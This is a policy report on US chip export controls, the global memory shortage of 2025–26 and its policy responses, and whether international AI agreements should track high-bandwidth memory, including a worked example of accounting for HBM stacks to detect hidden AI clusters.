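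No American company makes immersion DUV lithography machines, so controlling American sales alone would not stop China from buying them. Restrictions on other American tools can also send more business to foreign suppliers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Securing Technological Leadership?* that Chinese companies facing US controls bought more lithography machines from ASML, and that the Dutch government restricted those sales only several years later.

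A joint Dutch and Japanese control on immersion lithography machines would be far more effective. ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan are the established suppliers, and CSIS estimates that China's own lithography production meets only about 1% of its needs. If both governments blocked sales to China, Chinese fabs would have almost nowhere else to buy the machines in quantity.

The MATCH Act's chokepoint test applies the same logic. Foreign availability is thus a good argument against unilateral US controls, but a weaker one against controls that every major supplier must follow.

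Officials would still need to repeat the test, because Chinese toolmakers may improve, perhaps faster if they lose access to foreign machines. The MATCH Act as introduced did not allow repeat tests, because it fixed the comparison at the date of enactment.

### Lost sales

The broadest argument for restraint is that controls are costly. The Internet Governance Project argues that restrictions on Chinese memory makers raise prices and protect Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from competition. It points out that Micron spent years lobbying Washington to blacklist Chinese rivals. CSIS adds that China could retaliate against American and European companies. The best-measured cost is the loss to companies that can no longer sell their products.

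Crosignani and colleagues, including economists at the Federal Reserve, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. Their analysis of share prices covered 250 events affecting 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. They estimated how far each supplier's shares departed from what wider market movements would predict, from ten trading days before the announcement to twenty days after it.

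The suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5%, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also declined relative to those of American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had not had a customer listed. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

The controls also discouraged sales that remained legal. Affected suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships in China. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared their goods would be resold to a listed company, or that BIS would list more of their customers. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up for the losses with new customers at home or in allied countries. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers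 and bought more from existing suppliers outside the United States.

This is strong evidence that export controls are expensive for the companies they affect. However, the paper covers listings in every industry, many of them unrelated to AI, and doesn't estimate the value of what the controls denied China. It also cites a theoretical model in which comprehensive semiconductor restrictions could raise American welfare. The finding about non-US suppliers gives advocates of the MATCH Act a reason to bring allies in, since much of the cost that brings no benefit comes from foreign competitors taking over the sales.

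Allied toolmakers could lose a lot of revenue under such an arrangement. ASML earned 27% of its 2025 revenue in China, according to CSIS, compared with about 16% in the United States, and Tokyo Electron depends on China even more. The MATCH Act would cost them only part of that revenue, because it covers only certain tools and facilities, and they could sell some of the restricted machines elsewhere.

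Controls on finished chips can be costly too. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on data centres could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, Technopolis News reports. But Kress did not expect Nvidia's overall revenue to suffer, because customers were already waiting for its newer chips. A company that cannot make enough to meet demand may be able to replace a lost Chinese sale with a sale to someone else. Most of the suppliers in the Federal Reserve study did not replace the Chinese sales they lost.

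### Research budgets

Opponents of wider controls argue that Chinese revenue helps pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. ITIF estimates that losing the whole Chinese market would cost American chipmakers $77 billion in sales in the first year. Those companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research and development in 2024. If that share stayed the same, their R&D spending would fall from $56 billion to roughly $43 billion.

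Full decoupling goes far beyond any of the proposals for memory and tools. ITIF also modelled a milder case in which entity listings cost American chipmakers 10% of their Chinese revenue. They would lose about $7.7 billion in sales, and the same method implies a fall of about $1.4 billion in their research spending.

Both estimates concern sales of chips, not tools, and the model assumes the effect on research rather than deriving it. ITIF considers this assumption conservative, because companies often cut the share they spend on research when revenue falls. But the model also assumes that the United States doesn't use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign companies can take all the lost business. The MATCH Act would prevent some of that.

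So far, however, companies affected by export controls have increased their research spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 large semiconductor companies from the United States and allied countries. It used their earnings calls to identify those affected by export controls, then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased their spending by 68%, compared with 27% for unaffected companies. After the US restrictions on Huawei in 2019, both groups increased their spending by about 30%.

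The review of the calls after the Huawei restrictions found no managers who said the controls had reduced innovation. Managers were similarly confident about research after the 2022 controls. But executives have a reason to sound confident to investors, just as they have a reason to emphasise lost revenue to Congress.

The companies affected by the 2022 controls were largely those selling advanced chips and the equipment to make them, so they also gained most from the AI boom. The 68% increase therefore doesn't show that controls help research, and the companies might have spent even more if they had kept their Chinese sales. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the controls left them without enough money for research.

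The data end in 2024, before the H20 restrictions and the MATCH Act. A toolmaker that lost much of its Chinese business during a slump in AI investment would have fewer new orders to replace it and might well have to cut research.

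## Whether policy should deal with memory prices and supply

Since late 2025, memory has been scarce and expensive worldwide, even for buyers unaffected by export controls. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM roughly quintupled in a year. The shortage has drawn carmakers, retailers and Apple into a debate that used to be mainly about China's AI chips, and some of what they want conflicts with the controls. For example, Apple wants to buy memory from CXMT, which advocates of wider controls want BIS to add to the Entity List.

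### Why memory became scarce

*Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI server needs roughly eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional one. Analysts at Jefferies estimate that servers now take 60–70% of all memory, roughly double their share of about 30% before demand for AI took off. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* (CSIS).

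Few companies can meet this demand. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). They had little spare capacity when the boom began, so they made more HBM partly by converting lines that had produced ordinary DRAM.

A wafer yields much less HBM than ordinary memory. HBM dies need extra room for through-silicon vias, and the stacking process ruins some of them. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, and it expects the ratio to rise with later generations. If a share *s* of all wafers moves from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and HBM needs *r* times the area, then:

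total output = 1 − s × (1 − 1/r)

Suppose 100 wafers each yield one unit of ordinary DRAM, and manufacturers move 20 of them to HBM, which takes three wafers per unit. The remaining 80 wafers still yield 80 units of ordinary DRAM, but the other 20 yield only 6.7 units of HBM. Total output falls by 13% and the supply of ordinary DRAM by 20%. If HBM took four wafers per unit, total output would fall by 15%.

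The Internet Governance Project puts the share of wafers used for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 2% in 2023 and expects it to reach 20% by the end of 2026. But manufacturers have also added capacity and moved to denser processes. The trade association SEMI, in *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), projects that total output in bits will grow by 19% a year. The move to HBM therefore slowed growth in the supply of ordinary memory while demand was growing much faster.

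Ordinary DDR memory has overtaken HBM as the main source of pressure. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the research firm Counterpoint, shows that DDR revenue rose by 500% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while HBM revenue almost doubled. Counterpoint attributes much of the growth to AI agents, which rely heavily on ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. Cloud companies used to install four AI chips for each ordinary processor and now install about two. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each ordinary processor has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

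Current prices give manufacturers a reason to stop converting lines to HBM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) puts the price of HBM close to that of conventional DRAM. If HBM needs three times the wafer area per gigabyte, it has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, which is less than three times the $1.90 average for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. A policy of restraining HBM production to free up ordinary memory might therefore achieve little beyond what prices already encourage.

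A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS, and takes three to five years to go from planning to production, according to Tews (2026) in *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips*. To open a fab now, a company would have had to start around 2023, when the industry was losing money. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor, told Roytburg about an executive who was waiting at that time for a better moment to build. The main new fabs are due in late 2027 or 2028.

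### How far prices have risen

Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they negotiate with suppliers every quarter. TrendForce surveys these negotiations and forecasts the average change. The table draws on SemiMedia's *Q4 DRAM pricing outlook* (2025), TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), Roytburg, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The last column multiplies the changes together.

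| Quarter | Date of source | Forecast change in ordinary DRAM contract prices | Price level (third quarter of 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 27 November 2025 | +45–50% | 1.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 2 February 2026 | +90–95% | 2.8–2.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 11 May 2026 | +58–63% | 4.4–4.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 3 July 2026 | +13–18% | 4.9–5.6 |
| Q4 2026 | 2 October 2026 | +10–15% | 5.4–6.5 |

Revenue figures support these forecasts. The industry took in $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $192.6 billion a year later, nearly five times as much. Counterpoint found that bit shipments grew by only about 4% in the latest quarter, so almost all of the recent revenue growth has come from higher prices.

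Price rises are slowing, partly because PC and phone makers can hardly afford to pay more. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) forecasts a rise of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, with quarterly rises slowing to 0–5% by the second half. At those rates, prices would still end 2027 about 8–31% higher than they began it. Shih expects prices to crash eventually, as they did in earlier memory cycles when companies that had built fabs during a boom all began selling from them at once.

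### What companies and lawmakers want

In NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), nine trade associations representing carmakers, cable companies, medical device makers, shops and others asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries for help on 3 June. Most of their seven requests are modest, such as supporting new fabs, monitoring the market and speeding up approval for products redesigned around different memory. The most interventionist is to ensure that memory production adequately serves every part of the market, although the associations did not say how. They did not ask for price caps or for permission to buy Chinese memory.

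In April, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on behalf of the car industry, after Ohio carmakers had warned that some plants could stop as early as May. Moreno's office titled its press release *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026), but in the letter he asked the Commerce Department only to work with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix to keep American carmakers fully supplied. Tews, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, proposed starting with a formal inquiry.

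Representative Ro Khanna blames the Trump administration for delaying subsidies under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip production. In a July letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he pointed to $458 million promised to SK Hynix for a plant in Indiana and $4.74 billion promised to Samsung for one in Texas. Khanna describes the Indiana plant as being for HBM and the Texas one for logic chips. Paying these subsidies on time might have encouraged further investment, but neither plant would have added much ordinary DRAM.

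Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix oppose federal intervention, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. They argue that interference with prices or production could distort the market and worsen the shortage. SEMI, whose members include chipmakers and their suppliers, took a similar position in its letter of 1 July. It asked instead for faster permits and an extension of the federal tax credit for chip factories. It also suggested tax credits for consumers who buy electronics, which would help households pay but would increase demand for memory that manufacturers can't yet supply.

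The manufacturers have a good argument against price caps, since high prices give them a reason to build. Their case for more public money is weaker. SEMI expects them to spend about $37 billion on DRAM equipment in 2026, less than a fifth of what the industry took in during the third quarter. TechInsights expects the three companies to have about $300 billion left from DRAM in 2026 after investment. Construction time and fear of another crash probably limit new production more than a lack of cash.

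Apple has been the most prominent company asking to buy Chinese memory. *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple approached the government in June for an assurance that BIS would not put CXMT on the Entity List. CSIS mentions a possible compromise under which American companies would use Chinese memory only in products they sell in China.

Representatives John Moolenaar and George Whitesides urged Lutnick not to authorise the purchases (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026). *Senators warn Apple off Chinese memory chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that two weeks later a bipartisan group of senators asked Apple to drop the idea. In August Lutnick said that the administration opposed the purchases and that he had told Apple so.

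Opponents fear that subsidised Chinese companies will take over the memory market as they did solar panels, by selling cheaply until foreign competitors stop investing. That concern is reasonable over a decade or more, but less convincing in 2026, when Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are making record profits and can sell everything they produce.

### Whether US policy keeps CXMT out

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project argues that the United States has caused much of the shortage by cutting Western buyers off from CXMT. He writes that the Western shortage would "collapse almost overnight" if Apple could safely sign a very large contract with CXMT. His argument combines controls on what CXMT can make, limits on who may buy from it, and buyers' fear of what Washington will do next.

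Tool controls can reduce the world's memory supply. If CXMT cannot get a machine, it may build less capacity or get fewer bits from each wafer. It has still grown very quickly under these controls, from less than 1% of the market in 2023 to 10% in the second quarter of 2026 (Financial News, 2026). CXMT might have grown faster with free access to tools, but Mueller does not estimate by how much.

The limits on purchases apply to the federal government. Mueller writes that CXMT's 1260H listing bars federal agencies from buying any hardware that contains its chips, but that description is closer to section 5949 of the defence act for 2023. From 23 December 2027, section 5949 will stop agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, YMTC or CXMT. Neither measure prevents private companies from putting CXMT memory in consumer phones. They do discourage a computer maker from using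 it in a laptop sold to both banks and the Army, because the maker would have to keep two versions separate.

The Entity List does not restrict purchases from a listed firm, so Apple can legally buy standard memory chips from YMTC, according to *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc reports that American companies need a licence to share product information with YMTC or CXMT, which they would have to do to order customised parts. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, has said the company doesn't customise memory much.

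Mueller therefore overstates the legal risk when he writes that listing CXMT would instantly freeze a buyer's supply chain. A listing could still reduce CXMT's output by cutting off American parts, and Congress could later restrict purchases from CXMT. Apple would not have asked for an assurance if it thought the risk was negligible. Mueller is right that US policy deters buyers, but most of the deterrence comes from politics and uncertainty.

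Even without that deterrence, CXMT could do little to end the shortage soon. If 900,000 wafers a month is 40% of world output, the total is about 2.25 million. Counterpoint Research puts CXMT's capacity at 320,000 wafers a month, or about 14% of the total, and CXMT already sells that output to other customers. If Apple bought a quarter of it, the world's supply would not increase, and the customers Apple displaced would have to bid for memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron.

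Relief has to come from extra production. CXMT plans to reach 420,000 wafers a month by 2027. The additional 100,000 would be about 4.4% of the current world total, less than a quarter of the growth in output that SEMI projects for a single year. The 4.4% figure may be an overestimate, because CXMT probably gets less memory from each wafer than its competitors do.

No one knows exactly how far prices would fall. If each extra 1% of supply cut prices by 5%, a generous assumption, CXMT's expansion would lower them by about 22%. Prices that had risen fivefold would still be about four times their old level. CXMT also plans to build this capacity whether or not Apple becomes a customer.

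CXMT has not been selling cheaply either. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, a Korean news report (박, 2026), puts its gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 at 89.5%, which means production costs were only about a tenth of sales revenue. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in the spring that CXMT and YMTC had not lowered their prices. Mueller refers to CXMT memory reaching some channels at far lower prices, but a company with customers waiting has no reason to offer Apple a large discount.

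Mueller's argument is stronger over a longer period. CXMT aims to double its capacity by 2030, and large foreign orders might help it do so sooner. A fourth big supplier would also make it harder for the other three to keep prices high after the shortage ends. Buyers would gain from that competition, but CXMT would also gain money and experience that it could use to make HBM.

### What the available measures would do

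Subsidies can increase supply, but not quickly. The government has awarded Micron more than $6 billion for two fabs in Idaho and one in New York, and the first Idaho fab is not due until 2027 at the earliest. A fab planned from December 2026 would open around 2030 on Tews's lead time, possibly after prices had crashed. Subsidies make more sense as a way to reduce dependence on Asia. Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS, and federal support is meant to raise that to 10% over the next decade.

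Tariffs would make memory more expensive for American buyers during the current shortage. Lutnick has warned foreign memory makers that they could face tariffs, which Windows Central interprets as a reference to Samsung and SK Hynix. Neither company would need to absorb the tariff, because customers in other countries are waiting for the same chips. The threat might persuade them to build fabs in the United States, but those would open too late to ease the shortage.

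The government could also require manufacturers to serve some domestic buyers first. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president put orders for national defence ahead of others. Giving carmakers priority would probably take little memory away from data centres, because cars use a small share of world output. Priority would not help much if the manufacturers no longer make the older types of memory that cars need. Smaller Taiwanese companies are filling some of that gap. Nanya, one of them, increased its revenue by 60% in the third quarter of 2026.

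Exporters of H200s to China must already certify that the sales will not delay American orders, which is a limited form of domestic priority. Moolenaar (2026), who chairs the House Select Committee on China, warned in January that these exports could still divert scarce HBM3E from American companies. Blocking the sales might free HBM for American AI companies, but it would do almost nothing for other memory buyers, such as carmakers. Half a million H200s contain about 70 million gigabytes of HBM. Even after allowing for the extra wafer area HBM needs, that is equivalent to only about 0.4% of a year's DRAM production at the rate of late 2026.

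Limiting memory exports because of the shortage would be legally difficult. The Export Administration Act of 1979 allowed the government to restrict exports of scarce goods to protect the domestic economy. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of that law, bases controls on national security and foreign policy and does not include short supply as a purpose. A few short-supply controls remain under other laws, such as the one on western red cedar. One for memory would probably need new legislation or a creative use of the Defense Production Act, which the government invoked in 2020 to keep masks and medical gloves in the country.

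Such a limit would also cover very little memory, because American fabs make so little of it. To cover more, Washington would have to stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling Korean memory to other countries, which South Korea would have strong reason to resist. That would mean using the foreign direct product rule for a purpose that the 2018 law does not mention.

Antitrust law offers another approach. Seventeen small repair shops and consumers have filed a class action accusing Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of conspiring to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million.

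High prices and a shift to more profitable products do not prove collusion, because each company could have made the same choices on its own. TrendForce describes "disciplined production cuts" in older memory for consumer devices, which investigators might examine. A successful antitrust case could compensate buyers and deter agreements to hold back new capacity, but it would take years and would not increase supply in the meantime.

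Making it easier for manufacturers to change parts may be the quickest measure. Carmakers and medical device makers have to test a new memory chip for a long time before using it, so they often cannot switch when their usual supplier stops making the one they use. Both SEMI and the device makers' associations want regulators to approve such changes faster. Faster approval would not increase total supply, but it would let companies use whatever memory is easiest to get, and few groups would obviously lose from it.

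### The 1986 agreement with Japan

The United States has tried to manage memory prices before, when it thought they were too low. In the mid-1980s, American producers and the Commerce Department said Japanese companies were selling DRAM for less than it cost to make. Intel and most other American companies stopped making it. In September 1986 the two governments signed an agreement under which each Japanese company would charge American buyers at least a "fair market value", which the Commerce Department calculated from the company's own costs.

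Japan also agreed to monitor the prices its companies charged in other countries. In a side letter, it accepted the American expectation that foreign companies would gain 20% of Japan's chip market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping to the agreement and imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of its exports.

The Japanese government then pressed its companies to produce less. Demand was recovering at the same time, and by 1988 DRAM was scarce and American computer makers were paying much more for it. Japanese chipmakers earned much of the extra profit. Micron and Texas Instruments, which had stayed in the business, also benefited, but few American companies returned. In 1989 a group of American companies planned a joint DRAM company called U.S. Memories. It collapsed a few months later, after prices started to fall and computer makers lost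 interest in funding it.

Samsung was not part of the agreement, and the high prices helped it expand. By the early 1990s it was the world's largest DRAM maker. The two governments dropped the price floors when they renewed the agreement in 1991. The 20% target was more successful, and foreign companies reached it in late 1992.

The agreement set minimum prices, so it is not a direct test of caps or of any measure now under discussion. It is most relevant to CXMT, because high prices in the late 1980s helped fund a competitor that the agreement did not cover, and high prices are now helping to fund CXMT. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) reports that CXMT made a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan (roughly $11 billion) in the first half of 2026. Keeping CXMT out of American phones does not stop it from earning this money, because it can sell its whole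 output elsewhere at similar prices.

### Smaller developers, universities and the pace of AI

Large cloud companies have protected themselves better than other buyers. Several have signed multi-year agreements that limit how far suppliers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Price ceilings now cover nearly half of all purchases by volume. Suppliers have also committed most of the additional output of data-centre solid-state drives in advance, which leaves little for buyers without agreements.

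A university or start-up buying one server at a time cannot negotiate such terms. An eight-chip AI server typically has about two terabytes of ordinary DRAM. At the average price of $1.90 a gigabit, that memory costs about $30,000, compared with perhaps $6,000 a year earlier. The AI chips cost far more, so the increase alone would rarely stop a purchase. The increase matters more for ordinary research clusters, where memory is a larger share of the cost. CSIS expects smaller companies, universities and governments to have less access to computing as a result.

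Small developers that rent computing are less affected by server prices, but they depend on what cloud companies charge and how much capacity those companies have available. If the largest AI companies use most of the new capacity themselves, the shortage will widen their lead.

Memory prices could also slow AI development as a whole. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that major cloud companies will increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and a further 50% in 2027. Memory's share of that spending would rise from 47% to 68% between those two years. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $53 would go on things other than memory, such as processors, buildings and networks. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 would go on those other things, a fall of about 9%.

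If those figures are right, high memory prices would slow investment substantially in 2027. The forecast may be too extreme, because cloud companies have little use for so much extra memory without more processors. High prices also did not prevent investment from nearly doubling in 2026. The physical shortage probably matters more than the price, because a company cannot install AI chips if no one has made the HBM they need.

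The shortage is a badly targeted way to make AI safer. It affects phone buyers, universities and small companies first, while the developers of the most powerful models can usually pay more or rely on existing contracts. It comes with no safety conditions, and it will ease when the new fabs open in 2027 and 2028. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might still oppose subsidies for new memory fabs, because those fabs would supply data centres as well as carmakers.

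## Whether AI safety agreements should count memory as well as chips

Unlike export controls, AI safety agreements would use hardware to limit dangerous AI development in every country, including the United States. Most proposals would count AI chips. Nearly all of these chips contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with exceptions such as Groq's and Cerebras's designs, so inspectors could also count memory to check the chip count.

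Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out why governments might regulate AI through computing power instead of data or algorithms. They give four reasons:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
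- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with one or a few companies dominating several steps.

The paper applies these four properties to AI chips and data centres, and treats memory mainly as one of a chip's specifications. Memory and chipmaking tools do not share all four to the same degree.

### Applying the four properties to memory and tools

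*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power draw of 10,000 H100s. Satellites can't find HBM this way. A stack is about the size of a fingernail and less than a millimetre thick, so inspectors would have to look for it at the memory factory, at the packaging plant or inside finished chips. Ordinary DRAM is also hard to track, because it is in almost every computer and phone. EUV lithography machines are much easier to find, because they are enormous and ASML knows where it installed each one. To track small tool parts, inspectors would depend on suppliers' sales records.

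Suppliers differ in how well they can exclude a buyer. A memory maker can refuse to sell HBM but cannot switch it off after the sale. Ordinary DRAM passes through so many distributors that it would be very hard to keep from one determined buyer. Tool suppliers have more lasting control, because they can refuse to sell a machine or, after selling it, refuse to service it. Parts suppliers have similar power if a fab needs regular replacements and cannot buy them elsewhere.

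Stacks of HBM are easy to count, and each has a known capacity and bandwidth, but they are a poor measure of computing power. Nvidia's H20 has about eight times as much memory per unit of computing power as the H100. A total for ordinary DRAM would be even less informative about AI, because most DRAM has other uses. Lithography machines are also easy to count, but the number of AI chips they help produce depends on how many hours they run, how many of the chips work, and what else the fab makes. Counts of the machines' parts are an even less direct measure of AI chip output.

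HBM comes almost entirely from three companies, and EUV machines from one. The same three memory makers dominate ordinary DRAM, but its buyers are spread across the economy. The four largest American chip designers use most of the world's HBM but, by Epoch AI's estimate, only about a tenth of its advanced logic wafers. A count of HBM would therefore track AI more closely than a count of logic wafers, which go mostly into phones and other products. Concentration varies too much among tool parts to generalize.

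HBM is worth counting as it moves from the memory factory to the packaging plant. EUV machines are also worth monitoring, as are any parts that a fab cannot run without and that few companies make. Ordinary DRAM is not worth monitoring. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving non-AI computing out of such schemes to protect privacy and limit economic damage, and the same reasoning applies to the memory in phones and office computers.

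### Which proposals include memory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods, has drafted a detailed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Members would have to put any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. The paper acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

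The draft explicitly covers memory production. Inspectors would monitor the manufacture of HBM and processors, then follow the chips through testing, packaging and assembly until operators installed them in declared facilities. If inspectors could not track a plant's production, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement. The draft also restricts research into better ways to make chip components, presumably including HBM.

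The draft also uses memory to define a cluster. Operators must register a cluster if it exceeds either the computing power of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Because the H200 has more memory than the H100, operators would have to register a cluster of H200s once it had ten chips instead of seventeen. The US rule on rented computing, by contrast, treats the two chips the same.

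Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends a memory limit because developers can now spread one training run across many small sites. In the usual version of this method, each site must hold a full copy of the model, so limiting the memory at each site also limits the model's size. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, notes that the draft does not restrict the memory attached to ordinary processors. Even this very strict proposal therefore leaves most DRAM unrestricted.

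Other proposals concentrate on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including MIRI's draft. Seven include a register of chip locations, six would track chip production and three include inspections of chip fabs. None of the comparison's categories is specifically about memory, though Koopmanschap and Barten cite the small number of HBM makers as one reason governments could monitor or halt production. They expect that as agreements cover smaller clusters, hidden facilities will become harder to find but production monitoring will remain workable.

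Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer to follow chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would go further upstream with a register of the tools and components critical for making advanced chips, and a separate registry of chipmakers' output and sales. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using satellites to find unauthorised chip plants and customs data to follow AI hardware and raw materials. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) bases its case on TSMC's dominance of advanced AI chip manufacturing.

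| Proposal | What it would monitor | Whether it includes memory |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chip production, tools and declared clusters | Yes, both HBM production and memory per cluster |
| Rahman | Clusters above a size limit | Yes, memory per cluster |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips from fabrication to installation | HBM makers are a point where governments could monitor or halt production |
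| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Critical tools and components, and chip output | Possibly, if the register lists HBM |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips and their supply chain | Chips are the unit to track |
| Wasil and colleagues | Chip plants, and trade in hardware and raw materials | Possibly, as critical AI hardware |
| UN | AI chips, because so few companies make them | The argument rests on TSMC's processors |

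### A worked count of HBM stacks

Nuclear inspectors already do this kind of accounting. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the accounts with measurements and surveillance. The difference between what the records imply and what inspectors find is called material unaccounted for. A similar account for HBM would be:

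unexplained remainder = opening stock + stacks produced − stacks in declared AI chips − scrap − closing stock

Suppose manufacturers make 100 million HBM stacks in a year, inventories are the same at the end of the year as at the start, and each AI chip uses eight stacks. The 100 million is a round number, but it would match the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 if a stack sold for $350.

| | Stacks |
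|---|---|
| Produced | 100,000,000 |
| In 12 million declared AI chips | −96,000,000 |
| Scrap | −3,000,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 1,000,000 |

The remainder is enough for 125,000 AI chips. It could be evidence of a secret project or the result of bad records.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need 800,000 stacks, or 0.8% of the year's production, so an error of that size in the accounts could conceal the whole cluster. If the builders collected the memory over two years, an error of 0.4% a year would be enough. The accounts would also have to become more accurate as the industry grew, because the same cluster would be a smaller share of output. The US licence exception for older HBM has a 1% tolerance, which would cover 125,000 chips if it applied to the whole industry in this example.

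Inspectors would need an account accurate to better than 0.8% of production, because they have to distinguish a real loss from ordinary errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the standard error of the account for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a loss of 800,000 stacks, they would need a standard error of no more than about 240,000 stacks, or 0.24% of production.

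Packaging losses are the most obvious difficulty. Epoch AI puts yields for the more mature version of TSMC's CoWoS process at 95–99%, and the HBM in a failed package is lost along with the processor. Making 12 million good chips would waste about 1 million stacks at a 99% yield and 5.1 million at 95%. The difference would supply about 510,000 chips. A packager whose true yield was 97% could hide the HBM for the 100,000-chip cluster by reporting 96.2%.

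Inspectors would therefore have to count scrap instead of estimating it from yields. MIRI's draft already has a suitable rule for chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and no one may salvage their components without permission. The rule would also need to cover failed packages and rejected stacks. Starting the count with finished, tested stacks would also make sense, because counting any earlier would require an estimate of losses during stacking.

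Epoch AI assumes that about eight weeks pass between packaging and the sale of a finished chip. At 100 million HBM stacks a year, about 15 million would be between packaging and sale at any time, so inspectors would need accurate inventories at the start and end of each year. Companies' published accounts are far too vague for this. Nvidia reported $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI's assumptions imply that between $0.8 billion and $2.1 billion of this was HBM. At $350 a stack, that range spans almost 4 million stacks.

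The required accuracy looks achievable with access to company records and warehouses. Manufacturers could number each memory stack, whereas plutonium in a processing plant has to be measured. False records would then be a bigger problem than measurement errors. The best reason to count memory as well as chips is that memory makers, packagers and chip designers all keep their own records, and someone hiding chips would have to make all of those records agree.

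Electricity companies have found stolen power in a similar way, by comparing the supply to an area with the total on its customers' meters. Parshall reports that BC Hydro in Canada combined this method with other data to locate illegal cannabis farms, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%. The comparison worked because the company could trust its measurements of supply, and an HBM account would likewise need reliable counts at the memory factories.

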